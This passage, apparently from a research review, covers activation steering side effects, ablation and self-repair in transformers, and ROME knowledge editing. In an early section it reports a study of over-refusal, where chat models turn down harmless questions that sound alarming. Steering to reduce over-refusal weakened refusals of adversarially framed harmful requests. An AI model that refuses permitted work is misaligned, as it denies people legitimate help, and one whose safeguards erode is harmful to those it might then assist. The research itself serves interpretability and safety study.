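An intervention is specific if it changes only what it should. Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the intervention preserves fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it preserves a closely related behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Robust specificity means that it preserves this related behaviour even on unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Of 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight had some test of general specificity, two of control specificity and none of robust specificity.

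Goyal and Daumé's main case is over-refusal, where chat models sometimes turn down harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to answer such questions. The models were meant to keep refusing requests that really are harmful.

Steering models to refuse fewer harmless questions passed the usual tests but made their refusals of harmful requests less reliable. With a method designed to protect genuine refusals, Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 43 per cent of a hard set of harmless questions to answering all of them. Its general knowledge score fell by one point, its mathematics score rose by two, and its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell by three, all within the noise. But on harmful requests in an adversarial form, safety scores fell in all 20 combinations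 of model and method. *Steering Externalities* reports the same weakness after steering towards truthfulness, better reasoning or tidier output with vectors made from harmless data. Developers therefore need to retest refusals even when they steer for an innocent purpose.

Results on the plain test looked so good partly because Goyal and Daumé used the same measure to set the steering strength. On separate validation questions, they chose the strength that gave the widest gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. Tuning this way is sensible, but it makes the plain test a poor independent check.

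They found the same pattern in a task unrelated to refusal, where they steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models kept their general abilities and could still answer from memory when there was no passage, but irrelevant passages misled them more easily. The vector had apparently strengthened reliance on context in general, which is broader than the developer intended.

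Fine-tuning may make steering less specific. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models against social stereotypes. The steering vector suppressed stereotyped outputs in models that had only been pretrained, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. This difference did not show in aggregate scores. Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours would overlap more and steering one would affect the others more. If they are right, this matters in practice because nearly all the models people use are fine-tuned.

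### Strength as dose

Most of these side effects depend on steering strength. Steering has no useful effect below some strength and does more harm than good above another. Developers mostly find the usable range between the two by ad hoc tuning, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). For one widely used method, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on a knowledge test by a couple of points, while large strengths visibly degraded the text. The same paper reports that inputs vary greatly in their response and that some move the wrong way, so no single strength is right for all of them.

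Siu and colleagues measured how far steering shifted the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They discarded any combination of layer and steering strength whose average divergence exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, steering had more effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled.

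At the upper end of the range the text itself breaks down. One way to detect this, which *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses, is to ask how probable the unsteered model finds the steered text:

H = −(1/T) Σ log P(token t | the tokens before it), summed over T tokens

A high H means the text is unlikely under the original model. But successful steering also raises H, because the steered model writes things the original would not have written, and text stuck in a loop can have a low H because each repetition is easy to predict. In SteerScope, many methods reached a strength beyond which even the target concept faded from the answers, so steering harder only added harm.

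Weak steering sometimes improves scores that it was not meant to affect. Yang and colleagues saw small gains in general knowledge on the 2-billion-parameter model. They tested so many methods and strengths that a few gains would occur by luck. When they reversed the steering direction, some gains vanished, which luck would explain, but others turned into losses, which are harder to attribute to luck.

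In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used hospital discharge notes to build a direction for each of 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory. They then added the direction that matched the patient while the model read the note. This raised the probability of the correct group in all 11 models tested, by 0.001 to 0.078, though the gain could be due to chance in two of them. The gain peaked at a strength of 3 for one model and at 10 or 30 for three others, then fell at higher strengths. For the remaining seven, it was largest at 100, the highest strength tried, so their true optimum may be higher.

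When three of the models wrote out their own diagnoses, steering with the matching direction added between 1.1 and 2.3 correct answers per hundred cases. Random directions did not help, and the direction for a wrong group made results worse. The method requires knowing the right group in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the hospital department often supplies it, but if a patient is in the wrong department, steering would push the model towards a wrong diagnosis.

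### A narrow intervention that worked

Gupta and Gupta report one of the cleanest successes. They had the same target as Goyal and Daumé's second task, which was to make the model follow a supplied passage over its memory. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they computed the difference in mean activations between cases where the model followed the passage and cases where it followed its memory. They then added this direction at the last token position in layer 21 of 28.

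The test of steering used 137 questions that the unsteered model could answer from memory, each with a passage that contradicted the remembered answer. The model followed the passage in 46.7 per cent of cases without steering and 56.9 per cent at a strength of 20. Steering made the model follow the passage on 14 questions where it previously hadn't, and never had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same size did not produce this improvement. Scores on two general tests of 1,000 questions each fell from 42.3 to 40.0 per cent and from 75.4 to 75.2 per cent. Recall without a passage hardly changed.

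Steering also changes how often the model gives a clear answer, so a percentage calculated only from clear answers compares different sets of questions before and after steering. Gupta and Gupta fixed the list of questions in advance and counted every one in the denominator. In a related experiment, the same correction changed an estimated effect from −4 to −16 points.

This is good evidence that steering a single direction can have a useful effect with little visible damage, but the effect was modest. Training the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers raised the figure to 75.9 per cent, so steering achieved about a third of that gain. A prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion reached 55.5 per cent, about as good as steering. The safety checks were also not very sensitive. The drop of 2.3 points on the first general test is about one standard error, so the real loss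 could be several points. Finding no harm in 137 cases is still compatible with an underlying harm rate of about 2 per cent.

The checks also mostly covered general specificity. Goyal and Daumé found that steering towards this same goal made models easier to mislead with irrelevant passages, which is the side effect most worth testing for here.

### Why stronger steering does more damage

One explanation is that large pushes take activations outside the range that occurred in training. Activations seem to cluster near a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible values, and later layers have learned to process only activations near it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a theory on this idea, but it assumes rather than demonstrates that reliability declines as steering moves activations off the surface.

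*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Its experiments moved a model's activations from one day of the week to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, while the model solved problems like finding the day four days after Monday. The model's answers changed naturally when the activations followed a path fitted to its own activations, but not when they followed a straight line, because the straight line passes through a region that corresponds to no day. If the seven days were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 0.22 from the centre. A push can therefore move activations outside their natural range without being large.

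The rival explanation does not require a boundary. If steering shifts every overlapping or shared feature in proportion to the steering strength, the damage grows with strength from the start. A sudden collapse would also be consistent with this explanation, because a steadily growing shift can push many features past their thresholds at about the same strength.

Gupta and Gupta measured a KL divergence at the steered position of 0.019 at a strength of 10, 0.076 at 20, 0.170 at 30 and 0.303 at 40. This is almost exactly proportional to the square of the strength, as expected if the model's scores for each next token shift in proportion to the strength. The divergence grew steadily with no sign of a boundary, even though the benefit to the target peaked at 30. But 40 is only about 39 per cent of the length of a typical activation, and the measurement covers only one position, whereas errors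 can build up over a long answer.

In one Gemma model, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a push of 100 along the matching disease direction raised the probability of the right answer by 0.006, while pushes of the same size in random directions lowered it by about 0.035. Random directions have no particular link to the task, so the drop probably comes from the size of the push.

Both processes may well operate at once, and a simple formula shows how they would combine. Let the change in some unrelated score be

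ΔS = bα − cα²

The first term is the effect of overlap or sharing, which is proportional to steering strength. It may help or harm, and it changes sign when the steering is reversed. The second is general disruption, which harms in either direction. With b = 4 and c = 1, a strength of 1 adds 3 points, 2 adds 4 points, 4 adds nothing and 6 subtracts 12, while a strength of −1 subtracts 5. These values reproduce the gains from weak steering, their reversal and the eventual collapse.

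The two terms also need different remedies. Estimating the direction more accurately can reduce the part of b that comes from estimation error, but not c. Keeping activations within their natural range should reduce c, but it would not remove side effects that arise because the model also uses the target for something else. Researchers could estimate both terms by steering with equal strength in opposite directions. Half the difference between the two resulting changes gives bα, and half their sum gives −cα².

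## Removing a component, redundancy and self-repair

Ablation takes something away from a model's activations, whereas steering adds to them. If a model loses an ability when a researcher ablates one attention head (one of the units that work side by side in an attention block), the head evidently mattered. But a small change doesn't show that the head does little, because other components may do the same job, or their contributions may change once the head is gone. The measured effect also depends on what the researcher puts in the head's place.

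### Three ways to ablate

A zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the usual output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt them even when the information it carries is irrelevant to the task.

A mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference inputs. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, the sentence should end with "Mary". They averaged over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the substituted output still indicated that a name belonged there, but not which name.

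A resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input. The component actually produces this value, but the result varies with the input chosen, so researchers average over many inputs.

Suppose a component outputs 5 on the input of interest, 4 on average and 1 on another input. Zero ablation lowers its output by 5, mean ablation by 1, and resampling from the other input by 4. Researchers using different ablation methods could therefore report quite different effects for the same component.

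A component can affect the answer directly, by raising the model's score for the correct next token, or indirectly, through later components that read its output. An ablation measures both routes together. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the difference between the total and the direct effect to define self-repair:

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the component's direct effect

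If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The first well-documented case came from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They traced the choice of "Mary" over "John" to 26 heads. Three of these, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The margin, the correct name's score minus the other name's, averaged 3.56.

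When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the margin fell by only 5 per cent because other heads supplied the name instead. The researchers called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the remaining two copied the subject of the sentence, which is the wrong answer.

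*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The rise in the backups' contribution therefore helped preserve the answer.

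Ablating only the name movers or only the backups understates the importance of each group. Ablating both together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component if researchers measure each component only in the intact model. Researchers have to remove the component it backs up to find such a backup.

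Two more heads lower the score of the correct name even in the intact model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that one of them suppresses tokens that are already in the text and that the model is about to repeat. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components make a second "love" likely, and this head lowers its score. Once the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the two heads have less to suppress. This change accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair.

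The backup heads, by contrast, pay less attention to a name when the name movers copy it. Ablating the name movers therefore increases the backup heads' attention to the name, and they copy it more.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a much larger model from the Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they made 15 replacements, each time swapping the output of a whole layer for that layer's output on another prompt.

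The researchers expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect, because ablation might also disrupt later layers. For most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

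In the study that named the Hydra effect, late MLPs also contributed to the compensation. They often lower the score of the most likely token, and they lowered it less after the ablation. At middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The compensation tracked the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, where the relationship explained 92 per cent of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs lowering the token's score less, rather than from components raising it more.

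### Self-repair in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda asked whether self-repair also occurs outside these narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads by resampling in several model families, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had directly supported the correct token sometimes even improved the model's prediction.

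Some of the repair came from simple rescaling. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that reflects the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented case, the original score is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The score falls by less than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

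Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that suppressed the token a head promoted, and suppressed it less after the head was ablated. In Llama-7B, where each layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that repaired most offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons responsible varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and their changes largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

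### Ablation as a point on a scale

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component. That comparison can't distinguish a second component that switches on when the first fails from one that always responds gradually to the first's signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore varies the strength of that signal.

One study tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. It paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' values with those from the paired statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

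Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The researchers define a midpoint m, a contrast Δ and a signed strength λ:

m = (a + a′)/2

Δ = a′ − a

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it is at the midpoint, so it carries no information about which statement is true. At λ = −1 it has the value for the opposite statement.

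Zero ablation can be far from neutral on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which pushes it past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, the same ablation corresponds to λ = +2 and strengthens the signal it was meant to remove.

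Mean ablation gives an average λ of about 0 if the reference set is balanced, but in one pair it reached a strength of 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of similar statements gives a λ near +1 or −1, depending on which kind of statement is drawn. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from ablations that removed different amounts of signal on different inputs. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on the ordinary text that Rushing and Nanda used.

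The next step was to measure how later directions respond. With the core at a given strength, the researchers replaced one later direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, whose core they had shifted by the matching amount. The resulting loss of margin is the direction's contribution, E. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. They propose that

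E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the contribution depends on the core. The relationship is affine, meaning its graph is a straight line that need not pass through zero. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

An invented example shows how a counterweight can look like self-repair. Let own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. The direction contributes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 in the intact model and +0.5 when the core's signal is gone. If the core had been adding 4 to the margin, removing its signal would lower the total from 3.0 to 0.5. That is a loss of 2.5 instead of 4, so 1.5 appears to have been repaired. The direction's contribution followed the same line throughout (at half signal strength it was −0.25), but a researcher who saw only the two end states might wrongly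 conclude that a dormant component had switched on.

The real counterweights mostly changed less dramatically. The strongest one in Qwen had an own value of about −1.8 and a slope of about −1.2, so removing the core's signal would reduce its opposition from about 3.0 to 1.8 but not turn it into support. A Gemma neuron that promotes the word "wrong" did switch from opposition to support, moving from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements, but only as the researchers pushed the core past neutral towards the opposite verdict.

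### How well the affine law holds

Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions from the models' weights alone, before varying any strengths. They looked for directions that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions downstream of the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. The researchers describe these 68 as following the law, but they tested only the slope, and a curved response could also pass that test. The balance between counterweights and relays may also differ among directions that don't correspond to readable words.

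Predicting new measurements is a better test of the law's shape. The researchers fitted each line at strengths of +1, 0 and −1, allowing separate own values for true and false statements, and then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by 9 per cent of a direction's range and, depending on the model, explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance.

These results are evidence against a sudden switch in most of the directions, but the new strengths lay between the ones used for fitting, so many smooth curves would pass the test. A quadratic curve predicted the new points with about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, relative to measurement noise. The responses are better described as smooth and roughly linear. Beyond λ = −1 they flatten out, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines.

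The weights provide some independent evidence that the connections exist before any ablation. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues calculated how closely its input weights align with what the core neurons write to the residual stream. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ in the four models. It doesn't predict the sign of γ, so it can't show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the intact model as with the size of γ.

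The researchers then returned to GPT-2 small and varied the signal in two of the name movers. Seven of ten later heads in the known circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied was by far the most responsive, with a slope of −0.89. Five of the others were backup heads, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

These backup heads seem to have been held back by the name movers rather than opposing the answer, so calling them counterweights is imprecise. A negative slope means only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens, and a head can do that while supporting the correct answer all along. The backups that Gong and colleagues measured made a combined positive direct contribution of 0.57 before any ablation.

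The claim also has to be true in a weak sense, because a model's weights are fixed while it runs, so its capacity to respond to any ablation must already exist. The gradual response in most of the directions tested is the informative finding. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

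The evidence for a single explanation is therefore limited. Apart from the GPT-2 test, it comes from one true/false task, measured at one token, on statements that the models already judged correctly. It also provides little information about rescaling. In the directions that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change, but they swapped the core's values instead of deleting them, and a swap does not necessarily shrink the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda's conclusion that several mechanisms contribute still seems right for ordinary text.

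### Telling the explanations apart

Several arrangements can make an ablation look harmless. Redundant components do the same job all the time, and either one is enough. A backup contributes little until the main component is removed. A counterweight, in the strict sense, opposes the main component's effect and weakens when that component is removed.

Ablating both components does not distinguish these cases. Suppose a core component adds 4 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts 1.5, but only when the core is active. The intact margin is 2.5. Ablating the core lowers the margin by 2.5 and ablating the counterweight raises it by 1.5, so the separate effects add up to a drop of 1.0. Ablating both lowers the margin by 2.5, which is more than that sum, as it would be with a backup. The factor of 1.9 that Gong and colleagues found therefore shows that the components interact, but not how.

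The table lists other, more informative experiments and the result to expect from each. A is the main component and B is the suspected compensator.

| Arrangement | Ablate B alone | B's contribution after A is ablated | Ablate A and hold B at its intact output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Little change | Stays the same | Answer still survives |
| Backup | Little change | Rises from near zero | Repair disappears |
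| Counterweight | Correct answer gets stronger | Becomes less negative | Repair disappears |

Holding B fixed distinguishes redundancy from a backup or a counterweight, and ablating B alone distinguishes a backup from a counterweight. Varying the strength of A's signal then shows whether B responds gradually or switches on at a threshold. Gong and colleagues tested this coarsely by removing more and more name movers. The backups' response grew as they did so, which fits a gradual response.

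Components can fall between these categories. The GPT-2 backup heads contribute in the intact model and contribute more after the ablation, so they are partly redundant and partly backups. Which label fits also depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda report that in more general text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation.

Feedback differs from all three because it requires a loop. In BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer, for example, blocking BRAF lets a signal through further up the same pathway. Within a single pass through a transformer, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer cannot restore an earlier component's output. A loop becomes possible when the model generates text, because each new token becomes input for every layer. A researcher could test for feedback by comparing how well the ablated model recovers when it reads its own output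 with how well it recovers on a fixed text. Recovery that depends on feedback should occur only in the first case.

The distinctions also affect what "important" means. If a later component completely cancels a head's contribution, removing the head leaves the output unchanged on that input. But the head could become important if a developer removed the later component, so a developer who wants to delete a component safely needs to know why the first ablation seemed harmless.

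### Why training might produce this structure

Compensation seems wasteful, since attention heads aren't deleted in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But the Chinchilla model showed the Hydra effect despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it might have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, which would encourage robustness in a similar way.

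Opposition could also be useful in itself. Language models train on a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the token that came next, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. In an invented case with two possible tokens, suppose the model's top choice is right 90 per cent of the time. If the model gives that choice a probability of 99 per cent, the average loss is 0.47. At 90 per cent, the loss is 0.33. A later component that tempers an overconfident signal would therefore improve the model, and it would oppose a strong signal more than a weak one. Wang and colleagues speculate that the two heads that lower the correct name's score are a hedge of this kind. On this account, self-repair is a by-product of calibration, because removing the signal also removes the opposition to it.

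Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers each reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. If an early head has already supplied the name, later heads that could also supply it have nothing to add. If a researcher removes the early head, the name is still missing when the later heads run, so they supply it.

Some experiments support this hypothesis. Giving the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive made the backups move names too. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its own input made the head contribute less, as if its output were no longer needed. Other heads contributed more, however, and the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that perform basic operations, such as attending to the previous token. The hypothesis probably describes some tasks better than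 others.

Exact duplicates would be harder to explain, because little in training would preserve them. Wang and colleagues note that components can look redundant on one narrow task and still differ on the rest of the training data. The eight backup heads are consistent with this, since their behaviour varies in the intact model.

Whatever causes the counterweights seems to operate during pretraining. Ahmad and colleagues found the same main counterweights in versions of the four models that had not yet been tuned to follow instructions. In Gemma, 11 directions opposed the verdict in both versions, and all 11 came to support it in both when the researchers pushed the core far enough. Checkpoints saved during pretraining could help decide between the explanations. If counterweights exist to temper overconfidence, they should appear after the signals they oppose become strong.

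## Editing one fact

Ablating a component disturbs everything the model uses it for. A knowledge edit aims to change only one stored fact, such as the city of a firm's head office, and whatever follows from it. The best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one layer by an explicit formula, so we can calculate how widely an edit should affect the model.

### How ROME writes a fact

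In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Using a method called causal tracing, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the model answer incorrectly. In further noisy runs, they restored one internal activation at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. At that token, MLPs accounted for far more of the recovery than attention did.

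ROME therefore edits an MLP in a middle layer. The first half of an MLP turns the residual stream at a token into a long vector k. The second half is a matrix W, which turns k into the vector Wk that the MLP adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Wk is the value the model has stored under that key. An edit has three steps:

1. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the resulting keys to get k\*.
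2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when v\* replaces the MLP's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing other stored values as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here Ŵ is the new matrix, and C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises which directions are common among keys. The added matrix has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row.

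To see what happens to some other key k, multiply both sides by k and subtract Wk:

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × r, where r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The first factor is the intended shift in the edited key's value. The second, r, is the overlap between the two keys divided by the edited key's overlap with itself, with both overlaps weighted by C⁻¹. The edit moves every other key's value in the layer along the same line as the edited key's value, r times as far.

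Suppose keys have two dimensions and vary more in the first, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the edited key be (2, 1) and the intended shift (4, −2). Then C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 1), and the edited key's weighted overlap with itself is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The formula adds a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−0.5, −1) to W. A second key, (2, 0), has a weighted overlap of 1 with the edited key, so r is 0.5 and its value shifts by (2, −1), half the intended amount. A third key, (2, −1), has an ordinary cosine of 0.6 with the edited key, but its value does not change. Its weighted overlap is zero because C⁻¹ gives the first dimension, where the two keys match, a quarter of the weight of the second, where they differ.

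Shifts under the keys of other subjects are off-target effects, and keys that overlap less would reduce them. Facts about the same subject, however, can share a key. GPT-style models read from left to right, so when a prompt opens with the firm's name, the key at the end of that name is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the head office or the founder. The full shift applies in both cases, and only later layers can distinguish them. ROME also averages the key over many preceding texts so that the edit works whatever comes before the name, which should extend it to prompts like "The founder of the firm is". Any damage to the model's recall of the founder's name is therefore an on-target side effect.

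The formula also gives no reason to expect related facts to change correctly. A question about the firm's country also receives the full shift, but the search optimized v\* to produce "Madrid", not "Spain". A question that starts from Madrid, such as which firms have offices there, uses a different key, so the edit may barely affect the answer.

### Too little change and too much

Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for both problems with the RippleEdits benchmark. They say it contains 5,000 edits, but the three subsets they list (recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects) add up to 4,000. Each edit comes with roughly 20 to 25 questions about related facts. They scored only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge before the edit.

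The baseline method leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". The table compares this with ROME on the popular subjects, using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The examples come from an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling.

| What the question tests | Example | ROME | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 22.0% | 57.2% |
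| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| Facts that lead through the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Other names for the subject | The sibling of Prince Roger Nelson | 100% | 100% |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still a sibling | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same | 20.6% | 78.0% |

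The last row shows the damage that a shared key would produce. After the edit, the model got about four in five of these questions wrong, although it had answered them correctly before. The two perfect scores do not generalise to random subjects, where ROME preserved other correct answers only 17.8 per cent of the time.

Across the three subsets, LLaMA averaged 49 to 61 per cent with ROME and 81 to 83 per cent with the prompt. On the larger GPT-NeoX, the prompt had the higher average in two of three comparisons. One likely reason is that a fact in the prompt remains available as text, so the model can combine it with other facts at every later step. But the prompt has to include that text for every relevant question, while an edit stays in the weights.

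*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures for five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the methods correctly changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but turned 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed fixed from right to wrong. Even AlphaEdit, which confines the weight change to directions that a set of protected facts does not use, damaged 71.2 per cent of the facts that should have stayed fixed.

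Huang and colleagues then asked which edits did the most harm. Damage was more common when the keys of facts that should stay fixed were close to the edited key, as the formula for r predicts, and when those facts were densely packed. For facts that should change, moderate closeness was associated with better results, but very close keys could worsen them if the facts needed different answers. A matrix cannot easily give very different values to nearly identical keys. If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values must be 10 apart, W has to stretch that difference a hundredfold, and it will stretch similar differences between other keys too. Huang and colleagues stress that these are correlations across naturally occurring facts, so something else about crowded neighbourhoods could be responsible.

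### Popular facts

The logical consequences of an edit were especially hard to get right when its subject was popular. After Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model got 53.8 per cent of these consequences right for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. A popular subject has more facts attached to it, so an edit has more to update.

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied popularity on a larger scale. They built a graph of 432,562 verified facts about 100,015 entities and called a fact popular if many other facts in the graph have the same answer. They then taught four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters false replacements for chosen facts, and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong up to five links away in the graph. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains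 small added matrices, so their results are not direct evidence about ROME.

In all four models, popular facts were more likely to become wrong after a nearby update. Updates to popular facts also tended to damage more neighbouring facts, though this pattern was consistent only in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explains little of these effects, because pairs of entities with very similar names made up less than 1 per cent of all pairs. Their failure rate was about 63 per cent, against 35 to 39 per cent for the rest.

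It is less clear that errors spread along the links. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9 per cent of correct answers one link away turned wrong. The rate was 79.6 per cent at two links and fell only slightly with further distance, to 74.6 per cent at five. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 100 replacements from another dataset, 89.9 per cent of its correct answers to questions that shared no entity with the updates turned wrong. Much of the harm in that test must therefore be general damage from the training. The main experiments included a separate check for such damage, but its 50 unrelated questions are a small sample of what a model knows.

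Rehearsing some existing facts during the update lowered the average failure rate on Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8 per cent to 68.0 per cent with popular facts, 71.6 with rare facts and 74.7 with randomly selected ones. Popularity is evidently useful for choosing what to rehearse, but if only popularity mattered, rare facts should have helped less than random ones, and they helped more.

### When a single edit ruined the model

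Some early ROME edits did far more harm than this. Yang, Sun and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-J to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter (*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, 2024). When asked for a story afterwards, the model produced strings of brackets and fragments of words. Its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 per cent to zero, and it did little better than guessing on two tests of common sense.

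To find more such cases, Yang and colleagues edited a fresh copy of the model for each fact in CounterFact, a standard set of false replacement facts. They measured each copy's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss on ordinary text, which rises as predictions get worse. Some edits raised perplexity from about 50 to tens of thousands. The same thing happened in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2.

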